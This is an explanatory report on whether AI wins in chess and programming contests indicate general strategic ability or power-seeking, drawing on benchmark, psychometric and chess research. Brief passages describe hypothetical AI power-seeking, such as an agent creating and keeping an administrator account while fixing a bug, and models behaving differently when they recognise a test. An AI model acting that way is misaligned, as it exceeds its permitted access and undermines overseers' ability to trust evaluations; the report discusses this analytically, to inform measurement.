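# Whether Excellence on Narrow Benchmarks Indicates General Strategic Ability or Power-Seeking

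## What a high score could show about strategy and ambition

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now beat the best people at some tests with fixed rules and a clear measure of success. The oldest famous case is chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, puts today's strongest programs, notably Stockfish, far above Deep Blue and treats the contest between people and machines as settled long ago.

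Programming contests took much longer. At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a yearly competition in Japan for the world's best competitive programmers, an OpenAI system played an exhibition match against the human finalists. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). OpenAI also won the heuristic division, where contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended task. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) says the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they hoped would suit people. OpenAI sponsored the event, but Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten the company's entry a year earlier, did not dispute the margin.

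People draw two conclusions from results like these. The first is that a system that good at chess or programming must be a capable strategist in general. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a public arena where AI models play games against each other, comes close to this when it calls games a "robust signal" of general problem-solving intelligence. The second is that a machine that tries so hard to win a game would also seek money, access or control outside it.

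Strategic ability and ambition do not entail each other. A system could run a year-long negotiation superbly while staying within its budget and instructions. Another could collect passwords it has no use for, so clumsily that any administrator who looked at the logs would catch it. The theoretical argument known as instrumental convergence links ability to ambition by claiming that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same means useful, including power. But the argument needs premises about what the agent wants, which can't be inferred from its skill alone. Inferring strategic ability from a result in chess or programming therefore requires a different argument from inferring ambition.

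### Benchmarks and strategy

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Problems from past programming contests often serve as benchmarks. Most benchmarks cover a bounded domain, meaning a task with fixed rules, a limited set of moves and a clear measure of success. One example is the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Teams have five hours. Only perfect solutions earn points, and every minute counts towards the ranking, according to Google DeepMind's (2025) account of that year's finals.

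Strategic competence is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps in an open setting, with incomplete information and other agents who respond. Taking a company into a foreign market requires it, because rivals cut their prices in response, the data is incomplete, and no rulebook lists the permitted moves. Chess involves many steps and an opponent who responds, but the setting is closed and both players see the whole board. A programming problem has no opponent who responds. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* acknowledges that real decisions rarely rest on complete information, and announces new games of social deduction and calculated risk to address this gap.

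### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. A model may be able to write a flattering lie but hardly ever do so unprompted. Power-seeking here means a propensity to acquire or keep resources, access or control beyond what the task calls for or permits. For example, an AI agent asked to fix one bug would be seeking power if it created an administrator account for itself and kept it afterwards. A chess engine that captures a queen would not be, since capturing pieces is part of the task.

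Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form, and it helps with the question of ambition. For capability they use a standard model from the theory of human testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply failure changes to success as capability increases. A system whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The chance of success always rises with capability, so success on hard tasks is evidence of a high θ.

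Propensities behave differently, because a system can have too much of one as well as too little. Take a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500. On average these pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars. An agent that is too cautious takes the sure 10, a reckless one gambles on the 500, and both miss the best option. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit and an upper limit, and multiply two curves:

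$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

θ now stands for the propensity, and A scales the peak to 1. The result is a hill with its top midway between the limits. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, so that there is no such thing as too much, the capability curve comes back as a special case.

A separate possibility is that the propensity does not affect the outcome of the task at all. The chance of success is then the same at every value of θ, so even a thousand successes are no evidence for one value over another. Chess is such a task for power-seeking. No legal move gets an engine more servers or a bank account, so an engine that would take them given the chance gets the same score as one that would not. A programming contest is close to this if the system can only submit code.

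That argument applies only to the score. The training that produced the score could still have changed the system's tendencies, and it takes experiments to find out whether it did.

Measurement of propensities is at an early stage. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models towards one tendency or its opposite, and found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Capability and propensity together predicted success better than either alone. But the four propensities they studied were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows little about), none of which is close to power-seeking. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits, and cites the European Union's code of practice for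 AI among the sources that recommend considering propensities.

### The same score from two kinds of system

Stockfish is a specialised system that its developers built only for chess. It takes in a chess position and outputs a move, and it cannot take a negotiation as input. Even a very high score therefore measures only how well it plays chess.

Developers train a general model on many kinds of data and tasks, and may then test it in a bounded domain. The AtCoder entry seems to be a general model. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher described it as comparable to GPT-5.6, the company's general model at the time, with a small "harness", software that lets the model use more computing power on each problem. It may have won through abilities that it also uses on other tasks, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking its own work. If so, its score is some evidence of how well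 it would do on those tasks.

The model may also have won through familiarity with chess. Openings, annotated games and puzzles are abundant in public text, as Ciancarini and Pareschi point out, so a language model can look like a chess player while repeating patterns from its training. Researchers try to separate skill from familiarity by using unfamiliar positions, altered rules or Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places.

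OpenAI says it does not train its systems for particular contests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's Mostafa Rohaninejad saying this about the 2025 ICPC finals, where GPT-5 answered 11 of the 12 problems correctly. The claim comes from the company itself, and it leaves open how many contest-style problems the models were trained on, since a model can be trained on thousands of them without being trained for any one event.

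Many real entrants fall between Stockfish and a general model, so what their scores show depends on where the points came from. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with a maximum of 600 points. One of them, o1-ioi, was a general model, o1, with extra training on programming and a procedure engineers had designed for this contest. The procedure split each problem into its subtasks, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, grouped the candidates by their behaviour on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213. Fifty random picks from the same candidates would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points, and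 the model would not have that advantage on a task for which nobody had written such a procedure.

OpenAI later ran o3, a newer model, on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. Without the hand-built procedure, it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal line of about 360. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program's answers against those of a slow but reliable one, which could be useful in plenty of other software work. The two results show that scores on one contest can have quite different sources. They do not show that general models beat specialised ones given equal resources, because o3 had much more training and was tested after the contest.

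A more recent case has the highest score of all and is the hardest to interpret. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a general language model specialised for contests. The system scored 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems, against 498.27 for the best human, though in an unofficial run that the organisers did not supervise. On the previous year's problems, an earlier version averaged 304 points from single attempts and 502 after five rounds in which it submitted programs, saw which subtasks had earned points and tried again. Much of the score thus depends on quick, accurate marks from a judge, available up to 50 times per problem, which a firm entering a foreign market would not have.

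### What chess researchers mean by strategic reasoning

Even within chess, researchers use "strategic reasoning" to mean different things. Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026 by the part of the reasoning process each examined. The studies covered people, engines, language models and combinations of these. Different versions of the same work count as one group, and a group can be listed under more than one part.

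| Part of the reasoning process | Study groups, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of the board and the rules | 30 |
| Assessing the position | 43 |
| Generating candidate moves | 12 |
| Calculating ahead | 24 |
| Planning over a longer horizon | 17 |
| Weighing alternatives | 40 |
| Choosing a move | 63 |
| Explaining a move or plan | 9 |
| Reflecting on one's own reasoning | 10 |

63 groups looked at the choice of a move and only 17 at planning. The standard of proof also varies. Research on engines mostly tests whether the moves are good or the games are won, while 18 of the 28 groups on language models tested the more basic matter of whether the model makes legal moves and remembers where the pieces are.

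The gap between 63 and 17 reflects what researchers have studied and does not measure how well machines plan. It also results partly from the survey's rule that strong moves alone never count as evidence of planning. No one independently coded the whole set a second time. Better support for the rule comes from two experiments that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on positions that an engine had annotated, and it reached grandmaster level without explicitly searching through future moves. Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network of another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, and found internal signals about future moves that influenced its current choice. They could recover the best move two turns ahead from those signals.

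A program can play chess strongly without a search procedure, though at least one such program does something like look-ahead inside its network. Nobody could have determined from the moves alone whether it was looking ahead. Even proof that a program plans in chess would only show that it can plan when the whole board is visible.

### Two numbers: correlation and Elo

A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation. It ranges from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (both rise steadily together). The square of r is the share of the variation in one set that this relation accounts for, so an r of 0.3 leaves 91% unexplained. A high r does not show whether one ability causes the other or both depend on something else.

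An Elo rating measures a player's strength from results against other rated players. It rises when the player does better than the ratings predicted and falls when the player does worse. Player A's expected score against player B is $1/(1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400})$, so a player who leads by 200 rating points can expect to score about 76 points in 100 games, and one who leads by 400 about 91. This is the capability curve with an opponent in place of a task, and ratings are meaningful only among players of the same game. The programming site Codeforces uses a similar system. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports a Codeforces rating of 1673 for o1, higher than 89% of competitors, and 2724 for o3, higher than 99.8%.

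### What each kind of evidence can establish

Studies of chess players and contest winners can show whether people who excel in one area also tend to do well in others. They are weak evidence about machines, since human champions also have an ordinary person's range of other abilities, which a chess engine like Stockfish lacks. Correlations across many AI models are more relevant. They can show how well a score on one test predicts scores on others, and whether a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many tests, accounts for much of the pattern. To find out whether practice at one task improves performance on another, though, researchers have to train a model on the first and test it on the second. Tests in unfamiliar games and open-ended work come closest to measuring strategic competence itself, although their designers have to restrict the tasks somewhat to be able to score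 them.

Evidence on power-seeking has to come from sources other than benchmark scores. Theory can show that an agent with certain goals would have reason to acquire power, but not whether any actual system has those goals. Training experiments can show whether rewarding a model for success at one task changes how it tends to behave in others. In controlled tests, researchers give a model the opportunity to take access it does not need and count how often it does so. This measures the model's propensity under those conditions, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it. An incident in real use shows that a system sought power at least once without anyone staging the situation. It does not give a rate, because hardly anyone records the times a similar system had the same opportunity and did not take it.

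## What chess players and contest winners show about people

People who play chess score somewhat higher on tests of mental ability than people who do not. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, put the gap at half a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On most IQ tests it is 15 points, so the gap is 7 or 8 points, and an average chess player would outscore about 69% of non-players. The players' advantage extends to planning as well as reasoning and numerical ability, according to *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*

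### Chess skill and intelligence

A gap in mental ability between chess players and other people does not show that stronger players are cleverer than weaker ones. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) examined that question with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Each study measured some mental ability and also chess skill, usually through an official rating or a test of choosing good moves.

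Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlations with short-term memory, mental speed and acquired knowledge were almost the same, and the average was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in chess skill. At that correlation, a player two standard deviations above the average player in chess skill (the top 2 or 3%) is predicted to be about half a standard deviation, or 7 IQ points, above the average player in mental ability. Many individuals will be far from this prediction.

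Of the three specific abilities, spatial ability had the weakest correlation with chess skill (0.13), although chess might look like a game of spatial imagination. The correlation was 0.19 for verbal ability and 0.35 for numerical ability. For full IQ tests it was only 0.10, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. That figure rests on six results, and it rises to 0.24 without one group of elite players, whose correlation was −0.51.

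*The effect of chess on cognition*, a newer and much smaller study, compared 19 chess players with 19 non-players of similar general knowledge on 27 measures. The players did significantly better on one. With 27 measures and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results. But a study with groups of 19 would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three, so these results are only weak evidence against the larger reviews.

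### Selection effects among strong players

The correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 in samples of unranked players, who were all young, and 0.14 among players with official rankings. In samples with an average rating of 2000 or more, it was −0.10, again too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

One explanation is that knowledge gradually comes to matter more than raw ability as players improve. Another is a selection effect, because researchers who recruit at a strong tournament get only people already selected for skill. This weakens the correlation between ability and results in two ways. The players vary less in skill, and those with high ability tend to have practised less. A child who reached a national squad with ordinary reasoning ability probably practised a great deal, while a very clever child may have got there with less practice. Within the squad, the link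 between ability and results can therefore disappear or even reverse.

ACSH's *Chess Success* quotes the research team's suggestion that top players represent a "winnowed distribution of cognitive ability", but the evidence for winnowing is mixed. In the five studies that reported full IQ, the average was 120.5, well above the general population's 100, but the standard deviation was 14.8, about the same as the population's. Ratings were clearly less spread out in the ranked samples, where the standard deviation averaged 148, compared with 200 for the Elo system as a whole.

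A textbook formula estimates how strong a correlation would be over the full range of ratings:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2/u^2}}$$

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group and u is the narrow standard deviation divided by the full one, so u is 0.74 here. An r of 0.14 becomes about 0.19. On this rough estimate, the narrow range of ratings accounts for only about a quarter of the drop from 0.32 to 0.14. The rest could come from knowledge replacing ability, but the data can't separate that from two other differences that Burgoyne and colleagues point out. The ranked samples were older, and players in nearly all the unranked samples took a chess test instead of having a rating.

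Being a grandmaster is therefore modest evidence that someone is cleverer than most people, but the rating gap between two grandmasters is almost no evidence of which one is cleverer.

### Far transfer from chess lessons

The correlation could exist because chess makes people cleverer, or because clever people take up chess and stay with it. Researchers test this by teaching chess to some children and comparing them with others. If the lessons improve reading or mathematics, that is an example of far transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another that has little in common with it.

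Sala and Gobet pooled experiments that gave children chess lessons. Those children finished 0.34 standard deviations ahead of the comparison groups overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. But most comparison groups were passive, meaning they got nothing new, and children may do better because a new activity excites them or they expect it to help. Comparing them with an active control group, which gets some other new activity, removes that advantage. Only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10.

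There was more evidence on music lessons and on working-memory training, exercises in holding and manipulating information for a short time:

| Training, and what the researchers tested | Effect against passive groups | Effect against active groups |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, on mental and school skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working-memory training, on reasoning and school skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
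| Working-memory training, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The far-transfer effects nearly vanish when the comparison is with an active control group, while the benefit to similar memory tasks hardly changes. Sala and Gobet think this is because transfer depends on what two tasks share. Expert chess players rely on knowledge of tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help them with a task like reading a balance sheet.

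Later work mostly agrees, though there is a dispute about music. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) report that a 2019 meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses found no far transfer from any of the training programmes it covered, including chess and video games. But in *Near and far transfer* they also reanalysed a later dataset of Sala and Gobet's on music and found an effect of 0.234. They argue that the original analysis left out some near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. The weakness in the chess evidence is that so few studies in the 2017 review had a proper control.

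Chess skill can still be a sign of ability. An employer who hires a strong player may get someone who reasons well, even if chess taught that person nothing useful for the job.

### From contest medals to careers

School olympiads are closer than chess to the programming contests that AI systems now win. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. About 22% of them later earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each extra point scored, out of a possible 42, was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations.

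The score alone explained about 8% of the variation in these outcomes, a correlation of about 0.28. That is close to the correlation for chess and reasoning, even though olympiad problems and mathematical research are in the same field.

Agarwal and Gaulé tested whether the medal itself helped contestants' later careers, perhaps by bringing opportunities or building confidence. They compared contestants who had just reached the score for a medal, or for a better medal, with those who had just missed it. The effect was close to zero, though the estimates were imprecise. The score seems to reflect something the contestants already had, whether from talent, practice or both.

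Opportunity mattered too. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries produced 35% fewer publications than those from high-income countries and were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate.

Former medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) received 14 of the 26 Fields Medals, the most prestigious award in mathematics, given between 1994 and 2018. Two of the four winners in 2026 were former contestants (IMO, 2026). *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) covers five school olympiads and 126 scientific awards. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won such an award, about 70 times the rate among graduates of ten leading universities. For gold medallists at the informatics olympiad (IOI), the rate was about 17 times that of the graduates. Biology medallists had won none of the awards, and chemistry contestants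 had won only one.

So how much a medal predicts depends heavily on the contest. IMO contestants showed some breadth, winning 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than informatics contestants won in all fields combined. But these are prizes for science, and only 1 in 56 IMO gold medallists had won one. Neither study measured whether former contestants negotiate well, run organisations or outmanoeuvre rivals.

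### The centipede game

Economists have tested chess players on something nearer to strategy. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop the game or pass. The pot grows with every pass, but each player does worse if the other stops next. A four-decision version, with the opening payoffs from the chess experiments, looks like this:

| How the game ends | White gets | Black gets |
|---|---|---|
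| White stops at the first decision | $4 | $1 |
| Black stops at the second | $2 | $8 |
| White stops at the third | $16 | $4 |
| Black stops at the fourth | $8 | $32 |
| Nobody stops | $64 | $16 |

Backward induction means working from the last move to the first. At the fourth decision, Black can have $32 by stopping or $16 by passing, so Black stops. White can foresee this at the third decision and stops there, preferring $16 now to $8 later. At the second, Black sees that White is about to stop, and takes $8 instead of $4. At the first, White therefore has a choice between $4 and $2, and stops. The two players get $5 between them when they could have had $80.

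In the full centipede game, which has six decisions and ends with $256 and $64, only 3% of games between students ended at the first decision, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013). When Palacios-Huerta and Volij had chess players play the game in *Field centipedes* (2009), 69% stopped immediately, as did every grandmaster. The two economists concluded that strong players use backward induction habitually and expect each other to do the same.

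In *Checkmate* (2009), Levitt, List and Sadoff then ran the game with 206 chess players at two American tournaments and got almost the opposite result. The player who moved first stopped at the first decision in 3.9% of games. None of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped there, whereas all 26 in the earlier experiment had. Neither luck nor a difference in playing strength can explain that gap.

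However, a player who understands the game perfectly may still pass. Suppose White believes Black will pass at the second decision with probability p, and plans to stop at the third. White then expects 2 + 14p dollars, which is more than $4 if p is greater than one in seven. Black might pass out of generosity or hope, or might not have thought the game through.

To test the reasoning without this complication, Levitt and colleagues had the same people play a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win, however generous or intelligent the opponent is, by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Nearly 60% of the chess players found this solution. Yet none of the people who played the race perfectly stopped at the first decision in the centipede game, and the best players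 in the race passed about as often as those who showed no skill at it.

That result makes the centipede game a poor test of the ability to reason backwards. It also suggests why the two experiments could differ so much. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's chess players knew when they faced another chess player, and they stopped less often when they faced students. Levitt and colleagues kept the pairs anonymous and told players only that their opponent was in another room, though most players probably guessed that it was someone from the tournament. Since a one-in-seven chance that the opponent will pass is enough to justify passing, a little extra doubt about the opponent could change what nearly everyone does. Players may also have seen a chance to earn more together at the experimenters' expense. Neither experiment shows which of these mattered.

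The race is better evidence that chess players can reason backwards in a new game, but everyone in it played chess, so it cannot show that they do so better than other people. Their skill was also fragile, and their play changed considerably when they could add any number from 1 to 10, which shifts the key totals to 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. That rule change is much smaller than the difference between chess and a trade negotiation.

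### Wanting power and getting it

Grigori Perelman earned a perfect score at the 1982 IMO and later proved the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for a century. He turned down the Fields Medal, a million-dollar prize and several tenured professorships. He is only one example, but larger studies also find little connection between intelligence and a ruthless personality.

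Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others) the "dark triad". In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013), O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues pooled 48 samples to test whether clever people are more exploitative because they are better at it, or whether less clever people manipulate others to make up for what they lack. The correlations between these traits and intelligence were close to zero, which supported neither idea. The traits are only a rough measure of the desire for power, since a narcissist may mainly want admiration and a person can seek high office out of duty.

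Intelligence has some connection with ending up in charge. In *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 after statistical corrections. The correlation was stronger when researchers used other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence than when they used written tests. Part of it may therefore arise because people assume their leaders are intelligent, or because groups choose leaders who seem clever.

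Together, the two meta-analyses give us a reason to distinguish wanting power from getting it. Someone may become head of a department because colleagues trust her judgement, even though she never campaigned for the job, while someone else may scheme for years without gaining any power. If ability helps people who want to lead and also attracts followers to people who don't, we would expect intelligence to correlate with leadership even if ability and ambition were unrelated.

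### From people to machines

All these studies compare people, who have similar brains and learn many of the same things as children. The correlation of 0.24 describes differences among people who share that background. It plausibly arises because several tasks use the same mental functions. For example, comparing candidate moves in chess and working through a reasoning test both require holding information in short-term memory. Stockfish's strength does not come from these shared human functions, so the human correlation gives no basis for predicting what else it could do.

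Although far transfer fails in people, it could still occur in machines. A child who starts chess lessons already has years of general learning, and a school course adds little to it. Developers can make contest problems a much larger share of a model's training, so the effects may spread further.

The results on ambition are even harder to apply to AI systems. The people in the personality studies had human wants, including some concern for status or other people's approval. A correlation near zero among them means the cleverer ones were no more ruthless than the rest. If the wish to dominate is a product of evolution, as some researchers argue, an AI system might lack it, however capable it was. An AI system might also take access it has no permission to use because the access makes its task easier, or for some other reason that no personality questionnaire covers.

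## How far benchmark scores rise and fall together

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared results across a set of benchmarks (it gives the number as both 17 and 15). For each pair, it ranked the models that had scores on both benchmarks and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

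These figures are far above the 0.24 correlation between chess skill and mental ability in people. If strategic work followed the same pattern, we could infer much more about a model from a contest win than about a person from a chess title. But the figures for individual pairs of benchmarks are shaky. Some pairs had only five models in common, and with five models a rank correlation of 0.7 or more occurs by chance about one time in nine. The median over more than a hundred pairs is more reliable.

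### From a table of scores to a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. Researchers now apply his approach to a table of scores with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark.

Researchers first rescale each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test marked out of 600 counts no more than one marked out of 100. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on until no variation is left.

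Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.73. The ten columns have a total variance of 10. Since no test differs from the others, they all get the same weight, and the first component has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.73, or 7.57. Its share of the total is

$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.73}{10} \approx 0.76$$

The other nine components split the remaining 24%, less than 3% each. One number per model therefore captures about three quarters of the variation in the table. But the 76% is calculated from the 0.73 and adds no information to it. Any set of strongly correlated tests produces a large first component, whatever the reason for the correlations.

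Factor analysis, a closely related method, divides the variation in each test's scores into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test, and looks for factors only in the shared part. In the simplest case, a test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same size and discard any factor no bigger than those in the random data.

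### One factor or eight

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 language models from a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in their scores. In people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

The tests were very similar, however. Of the 22 that Ilić kept, 19 were subject tests from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, so the finding is partly that models that score well on the virology test also score well on the marketing test. A later study by Ilić and Gignac used 591 models and 12 tests, and the figure dropped to about 66%. Krakauer recounts that they preferred to call the factor "achievement" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

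Scores also rise and fall together across wider sets of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), 131 of 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the first component.

Epoch AI uses this pattern to build its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve linking general capability to the expected score, much like the curves used for human tests. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score has no meaning on its own, but the differences between models' scores can be compared.

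When Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, the first component captured only about half the variance, so a single number does leave something out. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component that was just about large enough to distinguish from noise. Its largest positive weights were on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions (simulated office work, operating a computer, and building factories in the video game Factorio). Its largest negative weights were on two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

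If the second component is real, a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its general capability will tend to be somewhat worse at agentic work than that capability suggests. This matters here because running a company is more like the agentic tasks than like FrontierMath.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found a very different number of factors. They tested 60 models on 44 language tasks and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had clearly different profiles on the eight factors.

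Much of the disagreement over whether there is one factor or eight comes from differences in method. Maimon and colleagues kept adding factors until they had explained 85% of the variance, whereas parallel analysis usually stops sooner. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated. Ilić points out that rotating factors under that condition makes it mathematically impossible to extract a general factor, because the variance it would have explained is spread over the others. The eight skills may be more useful to someone choosing a model to summarise contracts, but they don't refute the general factor.

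### Models released years apart

Among children aged 5 to 15, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. Scores on different benchmarks could similarly correlate across AI models because they rise with release date, and the correlation could be much weaker among models released at about the same time.

Epoch AI warns that its correlations between benchmarks depend partly on the range of models each benchmark covers. METR, which tests AI agents, estimates the length of task each model can complete, and its results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. A benchmark that covers only models from the past year has no such easy comparisons, so it will tend to correlate less with other benchmarks.

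A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests would agree among models with the same release date:

$$r_{xy \cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xt}^2)(1 - r_{yt}^2)}}$$

Here x and y are the two tests and t is the release date. Take Epoch's correlation of 0.73 and suppose that each test correlates with release date at 0.8, an invented figure. The numerator is 0.73 − 0.64, or 0.09, and the denominator is 0.36, so the correlation between the tests falls to 0.25. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.25, their first component explains about a third of the variance, down from 76% at 0.73. The result is very sensitive to the invented figure. If it were 0.6, the correlation between the tests would fall only to 0.58.

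The effect is smaller in real data. Krakauer examined 19 models with scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in each benchmark, equivalent to correlations of 0.69 to 0.85, so 0.8 was a realistic guess. But the benchmarks also correlated with each other more strongly than Epoch's did. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

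Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a larger table, with 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different settings. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. This is a share of the variance that the tests have in common, so it isn't directly comparable with Krakauer's. The 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, which includes zero. With one row per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

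Release date therefore seems to inflate the general factor but not explain it fully. Newer models also have better training data and methods, as Zhu notes, so adjusting for date removes real improvement too. How much to adjust depends on the question. The raw correlation can be used to judge whether next year's models are likely to be better at both contests and negotiations. Someone choosing between two models released the same month, one of which won a programming contest, needs the adjusted figure.

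Adjusting for model size also weakens the dominant factor but leaves much of it in place. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted the scores for size. Ilić's factor correlated with size at only 0.48, which leaves 77% of its variation unexplained.

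Krakauer also claims that the general factor is declining. In the five-benchmark table, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers beginning to specialise. But each period had only seven models, so a single unusual one could change the correlations a lot. Krakauer calls the sample sizes a problem and the conclusions provisional.

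Krakauer also infers that abilities trade off against each other. After the first component was subtracted, most correlations between tests were negative, averaging −0.24. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five tests have nearly equal weights, the first component is close to their average, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities of similar spread that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The correlations between individual pairs of tests may still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53).

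### Predicting agents from simpler tests

A general factor would be most useful here if it predicted performance on tasks unlike those it came from. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried this with agents. They first applied principal component analysis to 77 models and a handful of standard benchmarks. The first component held nearly 80% of the variance and the top three about 97%. A similar analysis of models trained to follow instructions gave each one three component scores, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, and they used these to predict its error rate E on a harder set of tasks:

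$$E \approx h\,\sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

σ is the S-shaped curve from the capability formula. The other constants come from fitting the equation to known results, with h, the error rate of the weakest possible model, kept between 0.8 and 1.

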